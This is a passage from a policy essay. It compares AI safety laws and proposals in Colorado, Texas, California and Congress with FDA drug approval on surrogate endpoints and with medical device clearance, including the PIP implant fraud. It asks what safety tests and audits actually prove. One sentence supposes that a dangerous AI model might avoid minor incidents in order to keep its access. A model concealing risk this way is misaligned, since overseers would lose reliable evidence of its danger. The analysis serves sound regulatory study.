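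The ban was the only rule in the Act that made it unlawful to release a dangerous model regardless of what the developer had published. There was a respectable case for dropping it. "Unreasonable risk" sets no numerical threshold, so a developer couldn't be sure on release day that it was complying, and the state would probably have struggled to prove a violation before anyone was hurt. But courts routinely apply equally vague standards in negligence cases.

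### Colorado and Texas: defences for good procedure

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, but a law on catastrophic risk could easily treat evidence the same way. The Act required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it created a rebuttable presumption that a company had done so if it had carried out the Act's other duties. Developers mostly had to document their systems and disclose known risks. Companies that used the systems had to run a risk-management programme and write impact assessments.

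If the attorney general had sued a company whose software rejected older applicants, the company would have produced its programme and assessments, and the court would have presumed that the company took care. The attorney general could still have won by showing, for instance, that managers had seen the rejections and ignored them.

The Act also offered an affirmative defence. To use it, a company had to prove that it had found and cured the violation through user feedback, red-teaming or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This defence could succeed even if the attorney general had proved discrimination. Neither protection applied to claims under other laws, so a rejected applicant could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law.

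No court ever tested these clauses. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 Act on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act's postponed start date, and Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the original will not take effect. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. It requires companies to document and disclose how automated tools influence important decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

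The Texas act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bans a few practices, such as building an AI system in order to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. Ferraro and Saber observe in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (2025) that the act lets the state punish only a few intentional harms but expands its power to investigate. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, which presumes that a defendant used reasonable care.

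A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing", according to wording quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). This protection applies when a test finds a problem, whereas most safe harbours reward companies whose records show none. It has a sound purpose, because without some protection a company that looks for faults creates evidence against itself that it could have avoided by not looking.

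Read literally, the Texas defence requires a company only to find the violation, whereas Colorado's also required the company to cure it. A Texas company could learn from its red team that its chatbot was encouraging self-harm, leave the chatbot unchanged and cite the red team's report in court. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them, but curing it is not a condition of the red-teaming defence. The defence also fits oddly with a law about intentional harm, because a company usually knows its own intentions without red-teaming.

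The reference to NIST is harder to interpret. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* lists ways to discover a violation, and one item mentions substantial compliance with NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised risk-management framework, and ends with "an internal review process". The more natural reading is that a company has a defence if it follows such a framework and its internal review finds the violation, so a company that followed NIST's advice and found nothing would have no defence. DLA Piper instead lists substantial compliance as a separate safe harbour. If that is right, the state could prove that a company deliberately built a harmful system and still lose because the company's risk management was in order.

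### Certification by private bodies

A more ambitious California bill, SB 813, would originally have let private organisations grant protection from lawsuits. The attorney general would have designated these "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one. Legislators completely changed the scheme's legal effect before Newsom signed the bill in September 2026.

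| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over harm | What a claimant could still prove |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification at the time of the injury is a defence | Intentional misconduct |
| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took due care | Lack of due care, using admissible evidence that the court finds contrary to the presumption |
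| As signed, September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" | Anything the claimant could have proved without the audit |

Supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for a traditional agency to regulate. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a group of academics and civil society experts predicted that independent experts could write strong standards and keep them current while remaining accountable to government. The offer of protection would also have brought in companies that no law required to undergo an audit. The certifiers would have had to audit models before and after release, collect incident reports and withdraw certificates from models that fell below their standards. These checks could have produced much better evidence than a developer's own report.

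The committee's staff thought the reward was far too large. In their example, a company buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the March 2025 text, the pedestrian's family could recover damages from the company or the developer only by proving intentional misconduct. A company would also have had a reason not to investigate a certified product, since knowing about a danger might make its conduct look intentional.

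Certifiers would also have competed for customers, who would prefer an easy certificate. The bill's only penalty for a certifier that did its job badly was that the attorney general could revoke its status. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, added that the defence was unnecessary. A company that follows good standards can already cite them in court as evidence of due care, and if the standards are poor, the court can disregard them.

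The April 2025 presumption was a much smaller reward than it sounds, because a claimant in a negligence case normally has to prove lack of care anyway, and the presumption could give way once the claimant introduced contrary evidence. It would have mattered most to claimants who could not get that evidence because the developer held it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's successive summaries, shows that the 2026 revisions removed the presumption.

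The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, is one of the clearest examples of a law that limits what evidence proves. No company has to undergo an audit, and the state must publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. The clause on lawsuits prevents a judge from treating an audit as conclusive. But it treats "the fact that an audit has been performed" as relevant without mentioning the result. A company could therefore cite an audit that found serious faults, although the claimant would presumably point to those findings.

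Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the clause's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour. How much it should count depends on what the auditor examined. The Act defines a covered audit as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law, so a good audit may be strong evidence that a company is well run but weak evidence that its model is safe. The June 2026 draft required the most expert auditors to be able to verify that a system had achieved, and would maintain, an appropriate level of risk. The signed text instead requires expertise in assessing risks and in identifying the metrics and methods behind the assessment, which is more modest and more realistic.

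A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of auditors and requires each audit report to describe the audit's limitations. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own system before national and international standards were settled. Newsom has since ordered officials to speed up the work and asked for advice on placing auditors inside frontier companies.

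### Federal preemption and Amodei's proposals

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. President Trump can't do so by executive order, but in December 2025 he issued one aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* covers both the order and Hochul's signing of the RAISE Act that month. Federal pressure can weaken a state law without repealing it. When Governor Greg Abbott signed H.B. No. 149 in Texas, he told state agencies to protect their federal funding if federal law came to prohibit the state from enforcing AI rules. In Colorado, the attorney general promised not to enforce the 2024 Act that summer after a lawsuit in federal court, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

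If Congress replaced the state laws with a single statute, that statute's wording on evidence would apply nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require large developers to retain a federally licensed auditor, who would verify their compliance and assess whether their frameworks, monitoring and "mitigation of detected risks" were adequate. This goes further than a compliance audit, because the auditor could find a framework inadequate even if the company had followed it perfectly. It would help less with risks that nobody has detected.

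Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further that month and compared AI models to aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that fell short of "high standards of safety". Anthropic's accompanying proposal would have independent evaluators publish their view of a developer's risk report, including whether they disagreed with its main claims. This would give outsiders a second opinion on what the tests meant, which none of the state laws guarantees.

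Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under such a law, officials could act on a danger even if the developer had completed its assessments, but they would still need to decide how strongly a clean test result indicates that a model is safe.

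David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, Axios reported in December. Large developers can afford evaluators and delays that might put a smaller rival out of business, and the laboratories that already run these tests would strongly influence which ones the law adopted. SB 53 exempts small companies from most of its duties, but such exemptions address only the complaint about cost. The concern about influence, which also applies to the EU code, would be much weaker if a public body chose the tests and decided which results should stop a release.

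## Drugs approved on surrogate endpoints

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already decides which test results are good enough to approve a medicine. It generally wants evidence that a drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. For serious diseases, it can also accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a laboratory value or tumour size that stands in for those benefits. The law behind this route, called accelerated approval, allows proxy evidence but openly treats it as a proxy. The law is cautious partly because doctors had once trusted a surrogate too much.

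### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are almost four times as likely to die of heart complications, so doctors expected that suppressing the beats would save lives. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the beats well, and the FDA approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe arrhythmias. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs, although nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths.

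The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial did test it. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried the drugs while wearing a heart monitor. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, and the investigators randomly assigned only those patients to continue on the drug or take a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded to treatment, as measured by the surrogate endpoint.

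The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial early because too many patients were dying. The final results, published in 1991, covered an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

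About 8.3 percent of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5 percent on placebo, a difference that NEJM Journal Watch called highly significant. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control. Later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practices, because a doctor with 20 such patients would expect about one death in ten months without the drugs and about two with them. Non-fatal heart problems were equally common in both groups, so they gave doctors no warning either.

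### Why a correlation is not enough

For a measure to be a valid surrogate, a treatment's effect on it must predict the treatment's effect on the outcome. Predicting which patients will do badly is not enough, or as Fleming and DeMets put it, "A correlate does not a surrogate make". Extra heartbeats did predict death, but that alone did not make them a valid surrogate.

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate endpoint can fail to predict a drug's effect on the outcome. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in causing the outcome. The disease may do harm by several routes, while the drug blocks only the one the surrogate measures. The drug may work by a route the surrogate misses, which makes a good drug look useless. Most importantly, the drug may have unexpected effects unrelated to the disease.

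Cholesterol illustrates the last problem. Across 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by an average of 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total deaths rose by 1 percent. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin cut total deaths by 30 percent. A regulator that looked only at cholesterol would have approved both simvastatin and treatments that did not reduce total deaths.

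To validate a surrogate, researchers need several randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. For each trial, they calculate the treatment's effect on both. They then check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate explain. It ranges from 0, meaning no prediction, to 1, meaning perfect prediction.

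One of the breast cancer surrogates examined in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) is whether any cancer remains at surgery after a course of drugs. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining cancer had less than half the risk of a relapse or similar event that other patients had. But a new treatment's effect on how many patients had no remaining cancer barely predicted its effect on relapses and similar events (R² = 0.03). One possible reason is that patients with less aggressive disease tend both to respond to drugs and to live longer, whichever drug they take. Another is that doctors treat patients more intensively when the first drugs fail, which can narrow the difference in survival.

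The second surrogate, survival without a recurrence, correlated much more strongly with overall survival. Its R² was 0.85 in eight trials of drugs for one type of early breast cancer.

Even a good surrogate can become unreliable. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease worsened predicted survival almost perfectly in ten trials of older treatments, with an R² of 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues point out that once patients have effective treatments after a relapse, the first drug's effect on relapse predicts less reliably how long they will live. They also warn that a surrogate validated on existing drugs may fail for a drug that works in a new way.

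### Two claims with different standards of proof

The FDA created accelerated approval by regulation in 1992. In the rule's preamble (Federal Register, 1992), the agency called the arrhythmia trial perhaps the most noteworthy case of a surrogate misleading people. One commenter feared that the rule would fill the market with ineffective drugs. The FDA replied that a company would have to show persuasively why its surrogate was reasonable, but conceded that whether a surrogate was good enough was "inevitably a matter of judgment".

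Congress later put the scheme into statute. Under 21 U.S.C. 356(c) (*Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*), the FDA may approve a drug that affects a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The agency must consider how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have other treatments.

This wording separates two claims. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (2011) requires the company to prove, with adequate and well-controlled trials, that the drug changes the surrogate (21 CFR 314.510). The claim that this change will help patients only has to be reasonably likely, and laboratory or epidemiological evidence can support it. A company therefore can't use the quality of its data on tumour shrinkage to imply that patients live longer.

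Under the regulation, the company must study the drug further if the link between the surrogate endpoint and patients' benefit is uncertain. Under the statute, approval "may be subject to" such a study, so the FDA can choose not to require one, but it must then publish its reasons. If the FDA does require a study, it must set the study's conditions by the date of approval, and these can include a target date for finishing.

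The FDA may withdraw approval through a faster procedure if the study fails to confirm the benefit, if the company doesn't pursue the study diligently, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly. It may also do so if other evidence demonstrates that the drug "is not shown to be safe or effective". Under that wording, the FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is useless. The company has the burden of proof, unlike in the benzene case, where the regulator had it.

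Doctors and patients learn about the uncertainty from the label. The labelling rule, 21 CFR 201.57, requires a brief description of the drug's limitations and of "any uncertainty about anticipated clinical benefits". FDA's *Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2019) recommends putting this description directly after the statement of what the drug is for. The label should also include a warning that continued approval may depend on a confirmatory trial.

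The FDA's model sentences vary in how much they explain. One reads, "This indication is approved under accelerated approval based on tumor response rate." A cancer specialist would understand the limitation, but a patient could easily take the sentence as good news. Another names a blood enzyme and adds that improvement in survival or symptoms has not been established. This one is far clearer because it identifies the conclusion the evidence doesn't support. Under the FDA's guidance, which isn't binding, naming the endpoint is sometimes enough.

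### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. That trial had not shown that the babies were healthier or more likely to survive, and its designers hadn't set it up to find out. (A premature birth is an "intermediate clinical endpoint", not a laboratory surrogate, but the statute treats the two alike.)

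Makena's confirmatory trial enrolled nearly four times as many women as the original trial. It found no significant effect on illness and death among newborns, and no effect on premature birth, the surrogate endpoint. The drugs in the arrhythmia trial, by contrast, had reliably changed their surrogate.

In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval. The company asked for a hearing, which the agency granted in August 2021 and held in October 2022. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) records that the manufacturer, Covis, accepted that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies. But Covis argued that the women in the trial were at lower risk than those in the first one, and that most lived outside the United States. The drug centre had looked for groups of women who might have benefited, including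 those with several risk factors, and found none.

The FDA's outside advisers voted 15–0 that the trial had not verified Makena's benefit. Thirteen also found that the evidence did not show that the drug reduced premature births, while one disagreed and one abstained. They then voted 14–1 to take it off the market, according to NPR's *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth* (2023). One adviser, the obstetrician Anjali Kaimal, supported another trial but asked whether "false hope" was any hope at all.

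The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, twelve years after granting it and two and a half years after its drug centre proposed doing so. Women could receive the drug throughout, though its side effects include blood clots and depression. Fortune (2023) reported that the agency had never before had to force such a drug off the market, because other companies had withdrawn theirs once the FDA made its intentions clear. Covis had the burden of proof, but the drug stayed on sale during the dispute, so the company had little reason to hurry.

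### Aducanumab and the list of accepted surrogates

Makena's approval was at least based on a trial that seemed to show an effect patients would notice. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* says the agency did this against the recommendations of its advisory committee and scientific staff. The FDA's statistical reviewers had found no association between changes in amyloid and how patients fared in the company's main trials.

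Those trials had tested the link on which the approval depended. The statute didn't prevent the approval, because "reasonably likely" has no numerical minimum and the FDA decides whether a surrogate meets that standard. Medicare, the federal health insurer for older people, responded by restricting coverage of drugs of this kind that the FDA had approved on a surrogate. It would pay for them only for patients in randomised trials that measured meaningful outcomes, although the FDA had been willing to wait for that evidence until after approval.

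Approving a drug on a questionable surrogate can also set a precedent. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, again against the advice of its committee and staff, after a small trial found a slight increase in a muscle protein. The FDA later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. When the Federation of American Scientists reviewed the four drugs, no completed study had confirmed that any of them helped patients.

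The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists more than 200 surrogates that the agency has accepted or would accept. It usefully leaves out those that supported an accelerated approval and then failed in confirmatory trials. But it doesn't show how strong the evidence is for the rest, and companies planning trials treat a listed surrogate as an accepted one, so a record of past decisions can start to work like a standard.

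The evidence that a surrogate predicts benefit to patients is often weak. Joshua Wallach led a review of 37 listed surrogates for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, according to Emory University. The reviewers looked for meta-analyses, which combine several trials, linking treatment effects on each surrogate to effects on patients. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports that they found none for 59 percent of the surrogates. Some of those surrogates may still be good but not yet studied in this way. In cancer, where researchers have done more of this work, only one of 15 validation studies in another review found a strong correlation between a surrogate and survival.

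Surrogates are also common outside accelerated approval. Among drugs that the FDA designated as potential breakthroughs and then approved by the ordinary route, more than half relied on surrogates in their main trials. Some surrogates are reliable, as blood pressure is for many drugs. But the special label and the confirmatory trial are requirements of accelerated approval, so a drug approved on a surrogate by the ordinary route can reach the market without either.

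### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug on a surrogate endpoint. The 1992 regulation had stated only an expectation that such trials "would usually be studies already underway", which was easier to ignore than a condition of approval.

A trial becomes harder to run once the drug is on sale. Patients who can get the drug by prescription have little reason to join a study that may give them a placebo, and the company has little to gain from a study that might end its sales. A company that must start the trial before it can sell the drug has a reason to recruit quickly.

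Congress also changed how the FDA withdraws a drug. The company now gets notice, an explanation, a chance to meet the commissioner or a delegate, and a chance to appeal in writing. The FDA must invite public comments and publish its response. It must also consult an advisory committee if the company asks and no committee has already considered the withdrawal. This process should be quicker than the hearing that Makena's manufacturer received, although the statute sets no deadline for a decision. It didn't apply to Makena because the FDA had proposed that withdrawal before the reform.

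The power over trials is also discretionary, since the FDA "may require" a trial to have begun. The FDA can therefore make exceptions for rare diseases, where finding enough patients can take years, but it can also waive this requirement, its best protection against delayed trials, when it is under pressure to approve a drug.

### The case for accepting some failures

Accelerated approval grew out of the AIDS epidemic. In the 1980s, patients were dying of a disease with almost no treatments, and they demanded that the FDA stop making them wait for conventional trials. BIO (2022), the biotechnology industry's trade association, cites the HIV drugs that the agency then approved on surrogate endpoints. Patients who would have died before the final results came in stood to benefit from getting an effective drug early, even if nobody could yet be sure that it worked.

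Surrogate endpoints can save considerable time. In the early breast cancer trials that Buyse and colleagues examined, it took about 6 years for 20 percent of patients to have a recurrence or die, but about 13 years for 20 percent to die. A regulator that insisted on survival data might have kept an effective drug from patients for years.

Approving drugs this quickly means that some will fail. If "reasonably likely" meant an 80 percent chance that a drug works, one approval in five should eventually fail, and a regulator with no failures would probably be rejecting too many good drugs. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tries To Shape The Accelerated Approval Reform Narrative*, FDA officials have made a similar point to lawmakers and others who regard every failure as a mistake.

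Kaplan's formula for criminal trials supports approving drugs on surrogate endpoints in some cases. Suppose that withholding a drug that works does three times as much harm as approving one that doesn't, as might be true for a fatal disease with no other treatment. The FDA should then approve the drug if the chance that it works is above 25 percent. The statute allows this reasoning by requiring the agency to consider the severity of the disease and the lack of alternatives. Under the same formula, an AI model that might cause a catastrophe should need a much higher chance of being safe before it is approved, because approving an unsafe model would do more harm than withholding a safe one.

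The argument for approving drugs quickly also depends on the later trial. In one early case where this system worked, the FDA approved the heart-failure drug flosequinan because it improved patients' ability to exercise, but required the company to complete a trial of its effect on survival. The trial found that the drug increased deaths, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

### Why a catastrophe cannot be a confirmatory endpoint

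The arrhythmia investigators counted deaths in two comparable groups and could stop the trial when the difference became clear, which is how they learned that a trusted surrogate was misleading. Eighty-nine people died in the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial, but the result protected hundreds of thousands of others.

Nobody can run a comparable trial to confirm that a safety test predicts AI catastrophes, because researchers would have to release models with good and bad scores and count the catastrophes that followed. The first catastrophe would be the harm the test was supposed to prevent, and it might then be too late to withdraw the model and apply the lesson.

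Regulators learn little from the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose ten models pass a test and none causes a catastrophe. Even if the ten count as independent trials, the formula behind the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 26 percent on the chance that a model that passes will cause one.

Kaur uses the theory of surrogate endpoints to argue that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. AI researchers can check whether a proxy does so for smaller harms, for example by comparing many models' attack rates in simulated hacking challenges with the number of security incidents each model causes after release. If the two were closely correlated, the challenges would be a validated surrogate for ordinary incidents.

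Extending that result to catastrophes would still require an inference like the one from extra heartbeats to deaths. The models that caused minor incidents might be careless, while the most dangerous model might avoid minor incidents to keep its access. Newer models could also weaken the correlation, as newer treatments did in colorectal cancer.

Withdrawal is also less reliable for AI. Some Makena was already in distribution when the FDA withdrew the drug, as the agency acknowledged, but that supply would run out. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. A law that gave AI models similar provisional permission would therefore need to specify warning signs that could end the permission before a catastrophe, and to require developers to keep their models where they could still switch them off.

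## Medical devices: US clearance and the PIP breast implants

The FDA also regulates medical devices, from examination gloves to pacemakers. For most of the devices it reviews, it checks only whether the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and a regulation forbids the company to present this clearance as official approval. In Europe, notified bodies, which are usually private firms, certify all but the least risky devices. One of them kept certifying a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), for more than seven years while the company filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

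### Clearance by comparison

Congress gave the FDA power to review new devices in 1976, after doctors linked a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield to serious infections and several deaths. The statute sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new device in the riskiest class normally needs premarket approval, for which the company must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. (One draft of California's SB 1047 used the same phrase, but it let the developer decide whether it had that assurance.)

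Devices already on sale in 1976 could stay on the market until the FDA could review them. This would have protected their makers from competition, so Congress let a new device skip premarket approval if it was substantially equivalent to an old one. Companies apply under section 510(k) of the original act, and the FDA "clears" the devices that pass.

The test for clearance appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012) and the rule that follows it. A new device must have the same intended use as an earlier one, its "predicate". If it also has the same technological characteristics, it passes. If its materials or other technological characteristics differ, the company must submit data showing that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one, and the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions. For example,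 a company that makes a bone screw from a new alloy might have to show that it is as safe as an older steel screw, without anyone having to show that the steel screw is safe.

The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an even older device, so small differences can accumulate, as they can under the EU code of practice for AI models. A device can't serve as a predicate if the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated, but the rule doesn't exclude a device that its maker withdrew voluntarily.

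To get premarket approval, a company must submit reports of all known studies of the device's safety and effectiveness, along with details of its components, manufacture and labelling. The FDA weighs the probable benefits against the risks, so approval doesn't mean a device is harmless. The agency once allowed the sale of a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. After approval, the company needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness.

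In the 1980s, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and 20 hours on each 510(k) notification. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28,246 devices that the agency cleared between 2008 and 2017 and 310 that it approved. Companies later recalled 10.7 percent of the cleared devices and 27.1 percent of the approved ones. Approved devices are generally more dangerous when they fail, and many are more complicated, so the lower recall rate for cleared devices doesn't show that clearance is the better test. But it is a reason not to assume that a device is unsafe because the FDA only compared it with another.

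### A rule about what clearance proves

Under 21 CFR 807.97, a finding of substantial equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A company that has only followed the notification rules commits misbranding, which is illegal, if it suggests that the FDA approved its device. Advertising a cleared thermometer as "FDA approved" would break the rule even if the thermometer worked perfectly.

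The rule forbids companies from creating one false impression, but it doesn't require them to explain what the FDA examined. A drug with accelerated approval must carry a label that describes the uncertainty about its benefits, but the maker of a cleared device can comply with 807.97 by saying nothing about the device's regulatory status. A patient may then assume somebody tested the device.

Enforcement seems light. *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), advice to manufacturers from the law firm Goodwin, counts four FDA warning letters that cited the rule between 2017 and November 2022. The agency was clearing thousands of devices a year, so either most companies obey the rule or the FDA catches few of those that don't.

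A 2023 review, *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives some reason to suspect the second. It compared the marketing of AI-enabled devices with the summaries in their 510(k) files and found significant discrepancies. But the researchers could examine only a sample, and a company can exaggerate what its software does without claiming that the FDA approved it. The researchers also stressed that they were not accusing developers of selling unsafe devices.

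### Lohr and Riegel

The distinction between clearance and approval has mattered most in court. Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker, and in 1987 she received one with a Medtronic lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. The FDA had cleared that model of lead in 1982, within two months of Medtronic notifying the agency.

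Lohr sued for negligence, and Medtronic replied that federal law blocked the suit. The 1976 statute bars states from imposing device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Medtronic argued that liability under Florida's negligence law would amount to such a requirement.

In the US Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), Justice Stevens rejected that defence. The federal government had let Medtronic sell the lead because the lead resembled older ones, through a process "focused on equivalence, not safety", and had never required a particular design. Stevens also quoted the FDA's clearance letter, in which the agency warned Medtronic, in almost the same words as 807.97, that clearance did not denote approval. The disclaimer therefore helped Lohr's claim go forward, though she still had to prove that the lead was defective.

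Charles Riegel also sued Medtronic, after one of its balloon catheters burst in his coronary artery in 1996. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, although the label gave a limit of 8 and advised against using it in arteries like his. Unlike Lohr's lead, the catheter had premarket approval.

The Court ruled 8 to 1 that the approval barred the Riegels' claims about the catheter's safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. Justice Scalia wrote in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) that premarket approval "*is* federal safety review", not an exemption from it. The FDA had found reasonable assurance of safety in a specific design and required Medtronic to follow it almost exactly, so a state court that demanded a safer design would be adding to the federal requirements.

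*Lohr* had allowed patients to sue when a state duty merely matches a federal one, for instance if a manufacturer departs from the FDA-approved design. *Riegel* left that possibility open but did not decide whether the Riegels had brought such a claim.

Both rulings fit what the FDA had examined, but they have an odd result for patients. Someone injured by a cleared device can ask a jury to consider new evidence that its design was dangerous, while someone injured by an approved device usually can't, even if the evidence emerged years after the approval. Approval therefore works much like a safe harbour for the manufacturer. The FDA can withdraw it after learning of a danger, but that doesn't compensate anyone.

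The evidence behind device approvals is not always strong. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* describes research on high-risk heart devices, which found that the studies supporting premarket approval were often weak, short and poorly reported, and frequently relied on surrogate endpoints. Between 20 and 51 percent of such studies remained unpublished.

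### What doctors understand

Doctors and patients rarely see the disclaimer in a clearance letter, though judges can read it. For *Physicians' Perspectives On FDA Regulation Of Drugs And Medical Devices* (2024), Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues surveyed 509 American internists, cardiologists and oncologists. Only 17 percent reported at least a moderate understanding of how the FDA approves devices, compared with 41 percent for drugs. UCSF Health's *Physician Survey Shows Lack of Understanding of the FDA's Approval Process* adds that doctors may believe these decisions rest on more rigorous data than they do.

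Younger clinicians are unlikely to correct misconceptions about how the FDA approves devices. Sangha, Redberg and colleagues surveyed final-year medical, pharmacy and nurse practitioner students at one university for *Health Professional Students' Knowledge About FDA Drug and Medical Device Regulation* (2025). Of the 175 who responded, 71 percent had been taught about drug approvals, but only 14 percent of those who answered the question about devices had been taught about device approvals.

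These surveys can't isolate the effect of 807.97, because the rule has applied nationwide for decades, leaving no comparable group of doctors without it. Self-reported understanding is also a rough measure, since a doctor who admits to knowing little about device regulation may still be suitably sceptical of a cleared implant. But if the disclaimer had taught doctors the difference between clearance and approval, more of them should feel that they understand the system. There is even less reason to expect patients to know the difference, since many rely on their doctors to explain it.

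### How PIP deceived its auditors

PIP, based in the south of France, needed a European certificate to sell its implants. Under the 1993 directive on medical devices, it chose a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to assess its quality system. TÜV approved the system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. When the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine their design. It received PIP's design file on 25 February 2004 and issued a certificate 19 days later.

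The file named a silicone gel made by the American company Nusil. From October 2002, the month TÜV first renewed its approval, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel that nobody had authorised for medical use. The certificates remained valid but described a product PIP had largely stopped making.

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, explains how PIP hid the substitution. The company deleted purchases of the unauthorised gel from its computerised purchasing records, and employees hid the gel when TÜV announced an audit. But PIP did not falsify its records of purchases from Nusil. They showed that its purchases fell steeply after 2002 and that it bought nothing from Nusil in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined.

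TÜV's auditors checked PIP's purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. They could have discovered the fraud by comparing the amount of Nusil gel PIP had bought with the number of implants it had made, or by asking Nusil how much it had delivered. A commercial court in Toulon found in 2017 that TÜV had never taken an implant from the production line to analyse its contents, had always announced its inspections and had never visited Nusil.

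TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounded, because PIP bought many materials and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to separate the relevant orders and allow for existing stocks. TÜV also cited official French figures that put the rupture rate of PIP's implants at around 0.04 percent between 2002 and 2007, about average for silicone implants. If those figures were right, the injury reports gave little warning until the end of 2009.

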